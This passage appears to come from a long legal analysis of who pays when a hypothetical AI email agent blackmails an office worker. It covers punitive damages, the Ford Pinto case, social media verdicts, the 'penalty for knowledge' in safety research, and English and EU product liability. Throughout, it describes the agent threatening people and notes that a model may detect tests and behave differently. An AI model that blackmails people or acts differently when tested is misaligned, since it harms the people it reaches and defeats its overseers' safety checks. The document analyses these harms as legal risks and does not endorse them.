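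OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan both appeared on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint. The bill, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines AI to include systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. This definition would easily cover the email agent, so a preemption clause that used it could affect claims like the employee's.

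### Would companies respond by promising less?

If a company can lose a case by breaking its own strict rule, its lawyers have a reason to recommend a looser one. The developer that set a 1% limit and released its agent at 5% was no less careful than a rival that released an equally dangerous agent with no limit, but the developer gave the employee's lawyer more evidence. If courts treated the 1% rule as the standard of care, they would punish the developer for writing it down.

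Safety policies have become weaker, but liability does not seem to be the main reason. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED. No court appears to have held any of them liable for breaking such a promise. Anthropic cited competition as its reason, although a company's lawyers may have given it other reasons in private.

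A looser policy also has drawbacks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped devise these policies, explains that one of their original aims was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A rule that a company may not train a more capable model until it has a particular protection gives its staff a deadline, which creates more pressure than a public goal that the company may miss.

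In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI defends the change with reservations. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Honesty also helps a developer in court. A developer that openly replaces its 1% limit with a 5% limit months before a release, and explains why, has not misled anybody or broken its rule, though it must still defend 5% as reasonable. If it changed the limit the week after its agent scored 4%, the change would look like an attempt to excuse a decision it had already made.

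The incentive to promise less is weaker when a plaintiff has other evidence. The email agent's memo would prove that the developer knew about the blackmail even without a published framework, so deleting a promise would not remove the most damaging document in the case. SB 53 also requires large developers in California to make some promises about catastrophic risks, though they can still keep them vague.

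Courts can reduce the remaining problem by following Indiana and telling jurors that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. A developer could then explain why it fell slightly short of an ambitious rule, but if it ignored the rule and the reasons for it, jurors would still know about both.

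## Does a record of knowledge raise the penalty, and does that discourage research?

Besides advising a company to promise less, its lawyers can advise it to find out less. Advice to find out less is most tempting where knowledge adds the most to what the company may have to pay, which is in punitive damages. Courts award these on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. If the email agent's memo exposes its developer to punitive damages, other developers may decide it is safer not to do the research.

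### What California punishes

A plaintiff can win punitive damages under section 3294 of California's Civil Code by proving oppression, fraud or malice with clear and convincing evidence, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains. This standard is higher than the "more likely than not" standard for the rest of the employee's case.

Malice doesn't require a wish to hurt anybody. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that a drunk driver may act with malice if the circumstances show "a conscious disregard of the probable dangerous consequences". The legislature later added conscious disregard to the statute, and in 1987 it also required the conduct to be "despicable".

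A rival that never tested its agent may be careless, but it cannot consciously disregard a danger it is unaware of. Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence but not for punitive damages, so the memo matters more there than in almost any other part of the case.

Who read the record also matters. Punitive damages, unlike negligence, require more than the researchers' knowledge. An officer, director or managing agent must have had the guilty state of mind or approved the conduct. A memo that stayed within the interpretability team would probably not be enough, but one that reached an executive with the power to stop the release might be.

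The hypothetical large developer should expect about 50 threats a year, so it is practically certain that somebody will suffer one. The developer would argue that a threat in one session out of a million is still not a "probable" consequence, and could add that if near-certainty across all sessions were enough, every carmaker would be acting with malice. The requirement of despicable conduct helps to separate the cases, because it directs jurors to what the company did with its knowledge. A developer would face little risk of a higher penalty if it made people approve outgoing mail while it investigated, but much more if it removed that step to win a customer.

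Section 3294 allows punitive damages only in addition to actual damages. An employee who cannot recover for distress or lost wages therefore cannot recover punitive damages either, however strong the evidence in the memo is.

### The Ford Pinto and its two documents

The best-known example is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway near San Bernardino. Another car hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body.

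Ford had crash-tested the Pinto during its development. At 21 miles per hour, the impact drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision with a Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The test results reached the executives who approved production. Harley Copp, who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that the executives went ahead to save money.

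The appeals court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, so its opinion is not a neutral history. It omits Ford's argument at trial that the Galaxie had been travelling at more than 50 miles per hour.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award, finding ample evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injury. It also noted that the sum was a tiny part of Ford's net worth of $7.7 billion. (It put the share at 0.005%, but the correct figure is about 0.045%.)

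The court did not rely on the Ford document that most people remember. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed that doing so sooner would not be profitable. The article also printed figures from a Ford memo, which put the cost of an $11 change to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $137 million. The memo put the benefit at $49.5 million, based on avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each.

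The figures are genuine, but the memo's heading ties them to fuel leaks in a rollover test. According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, the law professor Gary Schwartz found in 1991 that the memo covered rollovers in American cars generally, rather than rear-end collisions in the Pinto, and did not consider tort liability. Ford prepared it for the federal safety regulator in 1973, after Gray's death, so it cannot explain how Ford designed her car.

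The financial document the court discussed was a 1971 report by Ford engineers, which recommended waiting until 1976 to add a shield or bladder to the fuel tanks, at $4 to $8 a car. It estimated that the delay would save $10.9 million. The parts of the report included in the opinion give Ford's savings but no estimate of injuries. This report is a fairer basis for criticism than the famous memo, and a closer parallel to a developer that knows of a cheap safeguard and postpones it.

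The Pinto's overall record was better than its reputation. According to notes to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), it had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. But in another comparison, which covered fires after rear-end collisions, the Pinto's death rate was about 22% higher than that of similar cars. A product can have an ordinary overall safety record and still have the flaw that its maker's tests revealed.

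*Grimshaw* creates a difficulty for careful companies too. Negligence law and California's risk-benefit test both give a manufacturer reason to weigh costs against injuries, yet the court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz believed that many companies hesitate to do such analyses because jurors find them unconscionable. The email agent's developer can reduce this risk by counting victims' losses in full and then acting on the result. Careful calculations would not help the developer if its files showed that it had rejected a $600,000 monitor that would prevent $1.2 million of harm.

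A modern court would also limit the punitive damages. The jury in *Grimshaw* originally awarded 44 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution. It also told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, including whether it caused physical harm and whether the defendant was deceitful.

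### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first trial over claims that social media companies had addicted young users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury found that both platforms were negligently designed and contributed substantially to her mental health diagnoses. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from Google, then found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way.

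Daily Journal reports that the jurors voted 10 to 2 on the negligence questions. Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user* reports that they also found the companies had failed to warn of the risks.

KGM's lawyers had shown the jury internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives discussed attracting children and teenagers and keeping them on the platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Those documents are more about what Meta wanted than about what its scientists had discovered about harm. The companies argued that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems. A plaintiff with the email agent's memo would have a document about the danger itself, which is closer to Ford's crash tests.

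The verdict might encourage the employee, because it awarded damages for psychological harm. But KGM had used the products herself for years, whereas the employee never chose to use the agent and has to overcome California's limits on distress claims by people with no relationship to the defendant.

Six million dollars is very little to Meta and Google. The verdict matters because it could influence thousands of similar suits, as *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) points out. If a thousand plaintiffs each won as much, the companies would owe $6 billion.

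Those plaintiffs cannot yet rely on the verdict, because it is under appeal. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn it (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta then appealed in July, disputing the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). YouTube is also appealing (Vero Patriot's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

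In the same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta harms children's mental health and safety in violation of state law (WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that some safety advocates saw the two decisions as a sign that courts were changing direction.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

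Florida made a similar accusation on 1 June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims for product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state wants civil penalties and court orders, including a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

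Barmann reported that Florida also faults OpenAI for not knowing whether ChatGPT was safe. But only the warnings OpenAI is accused of ignoring would be good evidence of conscious disregard. These are so far only allegations, and their value as evidence will depend on what each warning said, who received it and what that person did next. An employee's general worry about moving too fast would prove much less than a test result about a specific danger.

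### Does publishing the finding help?

Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing warnings, and Ford's crash tests were internal. A developer that instead publishes its findings, as Anthropic did with its blackmail research, is hard to accuse of fraud by concealment. Publication also gives customers a chance to protect themselves and makes jurors less likely to think the developer deceitful.

A developer that publishes what it knows about a risk can still be found to have consciously disregarded it. If a developer publishes evidence that its agent blackmails people and then sells the agent without any safeguard, it hasn't hidden the risk, but the paper establishes that it knew. The developer therefore needs to be able to show what it did about the risk as well as what it disclosed.

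The email agent's developer published only part of what it knew. If an executive removed the part about replacement software to protect sales, the omission could be worse for the developer than the original finding.

### Why a manufacturer might choose not to know

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the underlying problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), which examined chemicals that may cause cancer or other diseases decades after exposure. To sue, a victim needs scientific evidence that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to produce that evidence, and if it does no research, usually nobody else will. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance".

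A manufacturer that tests its products may discover a risk and so give plaintiffs' lawyers their main evidence. Courts do not reliably protect the manufacturer, even if its testing programme is excellent. Wagner calls this the "penalty for knowledge" and concludes that a rational manufacturer will prefer not to look for risks. When Wagner wrote, there was no toxicity research on more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. Liability rules were only part of the reason. Testing whether a chemical caused cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, and customers mostly assumed that products were safe anyway.

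Wagner (2004) adds that when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money on discrediting public research that suggests they are causing harm.

Part of this argument applies to AI. It fits Rane's point that developers have little incentive to look for harmful behaviour. The majority in the Gilead case had a similar worry about research on backup drugs. Abungu would see a decision not to examine a model as another case of developers choosing opacity.

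But ignorance protects the email agent's developer less than it protects a chemical manufacturer. Wagner concedes that her argument may not hold for harms that appear immediately, because causation is much easier to prove. The employee has the threatening email and does not need the developer's research to show that the agent wrote it.

Ignorance is also harder to excuse because software is easy to test. Wagner describes an experiment to show, with 95% confidence, that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. It would need three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones for comparison, so nobody will ever run it. The large developer's agents, by contrast, complete three million sessions in about three weeks.

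The penalty for knowledge carries over much better, because conscious disregard depends on what a company knew. Even so, Anthropic and Google were still publishing unflattering findings about their own models in the autumn of 2026. They have other reasons to investigate, because an agent that threatens customers' staff is a bad product, and understanding what inside the model causes the threats may help to fix it. However, most of the lawsuits are only months old, and the first effects on research may be hard to see from outside. For example, researchers might write shorter memos or discuss awkward results only by telephone.

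### What each developer would pay

An invented example shows how much depends on the legal rule. Suppose the large developer spends $200,000 a year investigating its agent, and this leads it to the $600,000 monitor, which reduces threats from 50 a year to 20. Suppose also that every victim sues and wins. A liable developer without the monitor pays for the $1.2 million of harm the monitor would have prevented. If it knew of the danger and ignored it, it also pays an equal amount in punitive damages, as Meta and Google must under the Los Angeles verdict.

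| Developer | Threats a year | Yearly cost if only actual knowledge counts | Yearly cost if constructive knowledge counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and acts | 20 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Looks and ignores | 50 | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Never looks | 50 | Nothing | $1.2 million |

If the law counts only actual knowledge, a developer's cheapest course is never to investigate, but if it also counts constructive knowledge (what the developer should have known), the cheapest course is to investigate and act on the findings. Punitive damages do not change either result, because a developer that acts on its findings doesn't pay them. They deter a company from ignoring a finding, and they deter research only if the company expects to ignore what it learns or expects jurors to misjudge its response.

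That second fear is reasonable. Suppose juries sometimes treat the developer that installed the monitor as callous, and make it pay for the remaining $800,000 of harm plus another $800,000 in punitive damages. If they make this mistake more than a quarter of the time, not looking becomes cheaper than looking, even under the constructive-knowledge rule. Jurors therefore need to hear both what the developer found and what it did in response.

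### Five ways to make looking safer

California negligence law already goes some way towards holding developers liable for what testing would have revealed, because it asks what a reasonable developer would have known. This liability helps victims of companies that never tested, and it helps careful companies that compete with them. But in the example, testing costs a developer less than not testing only if victims of a developer that didn't test win more than two thirds of the time. They may win less often, because an expert would have to show what a test would have found in a model version that the developer may have deleted. The developer can also argue that any test that would have revealed the problem was too new for a reasonable developer to have used.

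Under Wagner's 1997 proposal, courts would presume that an inadequately tested product caused a plaintiff's serious injury if the product might have caused it and the plaintiff had normal or foreseeable exposure to the product. The manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. Basic testing would remove the presumption, and a comprehensive programme that found the product safe would give the manufacturer immunity. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof in a similar way in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a motel pool that lacked the required lifeguard. Nobody had seen how they died, so the court made the motel disprove causation.

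Required testing seems to produce knowledge. In the figures Wagner reproduces, 25% of drugs had no toxicity information, compared with 76% to 82% of ordinary industrial chemicals. But a developer can satisfy a vague duty to test with a weak test. If an agent makes threats in 5% of staged runs, a test of 20 runs will miss the problem 36% of the time, while a test of 100 runs will miss it less than 1% of the time. The model may also detect the test and behave differently. Wagner also accepts that a manufacturer with a worrying result from the minimum tests would have little legal reason to investigate further. AI developers could therefore run many blackmail tests without researching why the blackmail happens.

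Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability should make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a company pay for research it ought to have done. The remedy would help future users more than the person who sued, and a company would try to choose researchers friendly to it.

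**Penalties for wilful blindness.** In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as knowledge, because the company believed there was a high probability of a patent and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Although the case concerned patents, the same reasoning fits a developer that sees its agent resort to blackmail in testing and cancels the follow-up study to avoid creating a record. That developer already knows enough to count as consciously disregarding a danger. The rule would not cover a company that never ran the first test, and a manager could falsely claim that the study was cancelled to save money.

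Courts could refuse to let plaintiffs use published safety research against the company that produced it. Federal law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes out of damages suits, although plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual findings. Such a rule would benefit developers and everyone who learns from their research, but a plaintiff might lose the best evidence in the case. A company could also abuse the rule by publishing all its damaging documents somewhere obscure just before a trial.

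A narrower, fairer version could cover only complete findings that the developer published before the injury. Plaintiffs could not use those findings to seek punitive damages, but could still use them to prove negligence. The developer would also have to show that it had seriously tried to deal with the problem. The email agent's developer would not qualify, because it left the trigger out.

**Mandatory disclosure.** A duty to report dangerous findings helps deployers, who can change their settings, and rival developers, who can check their own models. But on its own, it may give developers more reason not to look for them. Wagner points out that American law requires chemical companies to report evidence of substantial risk but seldom requires them to look for any, so a company that tests voluntarily may face demands for more tests or a long regulatory proceeding. Disclosure rules for AI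 would have the same weakness if they covered only what a developer found. A rule that made every developer run specified tests and publish the results, good or bad, would remove much of the advantage of not testing. Developers could still write up the results too vaguely for customers to use, so the rule would need to specify which numbers to report, including the number of runs and how often the agent threatened somebody.

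## Do England and the European Union answer differently?

An English victim of the email agent would have to prove carelessness, so the memo would matter for much the same reasons as in California. The developer's knowledge will soon matter much less in the European Union, where a new product liability law can make a developer liable even if nobody at the company knew of the danger. The law covers software that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. But both systems offer little help to an employee who has suffered only distress and the loss of a job.

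### What English law expects of the developer

No English court appears to have decided a comparable case. The best guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. Its statement describes existing law and binds nobody. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts and lawyers have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (Whittaker advised on the new one.)

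According to the statement, contracts are likely to settle most disputes between companies, and negligence law to cover most of the rest. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that, under the statement, the maker of a specialised tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

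The email agent's developer is closer to the toolmaker, because it sells a finished agent with one job. If it sold only the model, it could argue that email was one of many possible uses. But the memo would undermine that argument, since the developer had tested the model as an email agent and seen it blackmail someone.

The taskforce's view on autonomous systems helps the employee most. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The memo records exactly this kind of act. Still, the taskforce accepts that courts may need to develop the law before they can hold providers liable for the most autonomous agents. It also applies a much stricter test to claims over misuse,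 such as a manager ordering the threat.

More surprisingly, the statement suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already issued updates to deal with risks. The taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the owner of stolen bitcoin sued the developers of the software. The Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers owed duties to owners, because they controlled the code and fixed its bugs.

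A&O Shearman sees a risk that developers will avoid helpful updates, but expects it to be outweighed by their fear of being found careless for leaving a danger unrepaired. That seems right for the email agent. The memo already makes the harm foreseeable, so the developer can hardly escape a duty by doing nothing.

### Proof and product liability in England

The test in English law is normally whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach. The statement suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards, such as a replay of the email agent's session. If the developer had not kept the records, a court could draw inferences against it or treat the employee's evidence more generously.

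English courts sometimes accept less than but-for causation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says that the final statement adds a section on harms to which several parties contributed through separate breaches. In these cases, a court may ask only whether each breach materially contributed to the harm.

*Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) goes further. Workers who had inhaled asbestos at several jobs could not prove which employer's dust had caused their cancer, because there was no scientific way to tell. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

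That approach could help an employee who had to prove the internal state's role, because a state that accounts for only 27% of the threats fails the usual test but still increases the risk. The developer has two good answers. First, English courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury. Second, they created the exception because proof was impossible, and an expert who can rerun the session hundreds of times may be able to provide that proof.

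Strict liability is unlikely to help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI in a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not an agent supplied purely as software. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, announced in July 2025 that it would review this gap. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that Northern Ireland must implement the new European rules, so an office worker in Belfast could have a claim that one in London lacks.

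English negligence law also requires a recognised psychiatric illness, not just ordinary distress, and lost wages alone usually count as pure economic loss. An employee with such an illness would probably sue their own employer first. English law allows these negligence claims, which California's workers' compensation system usually prevents. Employers also have a duty to provide a safe system of work, and the taskforce thinks this duty could make them liable for harm from an AI tool even if they had chosen it carefully. The employer could then seek a contribution from the developer.

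### When is software defective under the European directive?

A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces one from 1985 and expressly defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat AI providers as manufacturers and software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The developer therefore could not argue, as OpenAI has in Florida, that it sells no product.

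The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so the developer might still argue that a threat is only words. But the recitals also describe software as capable of causing damage by running, which is closer to the employee's complaint.

If another company built the agent, the model would be a component of it. The employee could sue both companies if the model itself was defective, and either could have to pay the full amount. If the developer is based outside the Union, its importer or authorised representative there can be liable too.

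A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the maker presented the product and what instructions it gave;
- how people could reasonably be expected to use it;
- whether it can keep learning after release;
- how other connected products might affect it;
- whether it meets safety and cybersecurity requirements.

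The directive's test for defects resembles California's consumer-expectations test, but it has no exception for technically complex designs, and claimants don't have to propose a safer alternative. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A system card therefore has little value as a defence.

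As in California, the internal state alone would not make the agent defective. A developer whose agent made one threat in a million sessions could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. That argument is weaker for blackmail than for an occasional misdirected email. The directive sets no threshold for how rare a danger must be for a product to avoid being defective.

### Responsibility after release

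Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they supplied the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within their control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it never does.

The taskforce's view is that issuing safety updates may help to create a duty of care in England, whereas under the European Union's directive the ability to issue them is enough to extend a manufacturer's responsibility. A developer that leaves its agent unsafe may have to pay for the resulting injuries, even though the directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates.

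An update after the start date may also bring an older product under the new rules. An email agent that went on sale in spring 2026 falls under the old directive, and lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software. But the new directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the day of the change. If an update in 2027 gave the agent a new and unforeseen tendency to threaten people, the employee could argue that the new rules apply.

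### Court-ordered disclosure and presumptions

Under the directive, claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the employee presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The threatening email and the system card would probably be enough. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form. If the developer refuses to comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

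Claimants would obviously seek the memo. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so sending the memo to the company's own lawyers might not protect it. A replay is harder to obtain. The recitals let courts order new documents that compile or classify existing evidence, but running a new experiment arguably goes beyond that.

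The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes. An email assistant that blackmails someone is arguably a comparable malfunction. Once the employee has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely. The recitals mention claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

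A developer therefore gains little by leaving its model unexplained. The employee can ask for the results of any research the developer has done on the internal state or, if there is none, argue that the lack of research makes proof excessively difficult. As in California, the employee may not need to mention the internal state.

The "likely" requirement may still be hard to meet. The recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that many national laws require, so the presumption may only bring some European claimants close to the position Californian claimants start from. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding versions of the "excessive difficulties" condition. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows such changes, since member states generally may not make its rules stricter or looser.

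### Can the developer plead the state of knowledge?

A developer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the recitals, courts must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular company knew. If the product remains within the manufacturer's control, the test covers the whole period of control. A discovery made after release can therefore count against a developer that still runs the agent on its own servers.

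The memo should normally defeat the defence, even though on a literal reading it is irrelevant because it records only what the developer knew. The developer has to prove that the defect could not have been discovered, and its own researchers had discovered it with existing methods. The developer might argue that an unpublished memo was never "accessible", because the EU's Court of Justice said in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the old directive, that knowledge must be accessible before it can count against a producer. That argument should succeed only if the researchers' methods were themselves secret and far ahead of everyone else's.

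Published research creates a similar problem for a rival developer that has never examined its own model's internal states. Anthropic's April 2026 paper shows how to look for the defect, though it doesn't prove that another model has it. The defence would be more plausible for a kind of harm that no known test could have revealed.

This defence does not excuse a developer who knew of a problem but not how to fix it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the old rules, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but said they could not have identified the infected bags. The judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even an unavoidable one. Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable when deciding whether a product is defective, and courts in the EU might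 follow them. The email agent's memo records a known danger with no known fix, but the developer could at least have required approval of outgoing mail.

Member states can restrict this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, and Germany will keep it for most products.

### Would the employee's losses count?

The directive lets people claim compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Because companies cannot claim, the customer's firm would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

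Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, described in the recitals as certified harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. An employee who developed clinical depression after the threat could qualify and recover lost income, with compensation for suffering if national law allows it, but one who was frightened and humiliated without a medically recognised condition could not. Under the recitals, pure economic loss and invasions of privacy also do not create liability on their own.

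Data protection law might fill part of this gap. The directive does not affect that law, and Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows compensation for non-material harm, such as distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. Britain has a similar rule. The firm is the more likely defendant because it gave the agent access to private mail, but the developer might also be liable if it handled the mail unlawfully. The employee would have to prove a breach of data protection law, and the threat alone may not qualify.

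### Which countries are ready?

Member states must bring the new rules into force by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany has since passed and published its law. As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

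At least four countries have passed laws to implement the directive, and others may have followed during the autumn. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot contradict a statute's plain wording.

### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

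The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that it would cover damage caused by an AI system's output or by its failure to produce one. According to AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability, the proposal included court-ordered disclosure and a presumption of causation when a company had broken certain rules. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

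The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the product liability directive excludes. German courts, for example, can award compensation for a serious invasion of someone's private life without proof of illness, if the defendant was at fault. The email agent's memo could help prove fault, but the employee would have to obtain it under Germany's ordinary, more limited disclosure rules.

The EU's AI Act regulates companies and gives victims no general right to compensation. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance in another way.

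Under the code, companies have up to 15 days to make an initial report if their model contributed to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, and up to ten if someone died. A company could therefore have to report a single employee's severe depression, although California's SB 53 would not require a report without a bodily injury. The developer would not have to report the memo as an incident, since the tests hurt no real person. The memo would belong in the developer's risk assessment, because the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

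### The same threat in three places

The table assumes that the developer released the email agent in 2027 and that Germany's new law applies.

| Situation | California | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee is distressed and loses the job, but has no diagnosis | Probably loses, unless a court extends the rules on distress | Loses in negligence; may have a data protection claim | Not covered by the directive; may have a privacy or data protection claim |
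| The employee develops clinical depression | Still faces limits on distress claims without physical danger or a prior relationship | Has an arguable claim against the developer and probably a better one against the firm | Covered, including lost income, if the agent was defective |
| The developer never tested the agent | Liable in negligence if a reasonable developer would have tested; a defect claim may not need fault | Liable only if it should have known | Can be liable without fault |
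| The firm is 60% to blame | The developer pays 40% of damages for distress | The developer can owe the full amount and seek a contribution from the firm | The firm's fault does not reduce what the developer owes the employee |
| Executives knowingly ignored the memo | Punitive damages are possible | Exemplary damages are possible in narrow cases, such as a calculated decision to profit from the wrong | The directive provides only compensation |

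The German rules also change the incentive to investigate. Suppose that all 50 people whom the hypothetical large developer's agents threaten each year had a covered injury and won an average of $40,000. A developer that never investigated would pay $2 million. One that investigated and ignored the result would pay $2.2 million, including $200,000 for the research. One that investigated and installed the monitor would pay $1.6 million, including $800,000 to the remaining 20 victims. The last option would cost the least, even though liability does not depend on what the developer should have known. But if fewer than two thirds of the victims had a covered injury, the developer would again save money by not investigating, and many people threatened with exposure would have no diagnosis.
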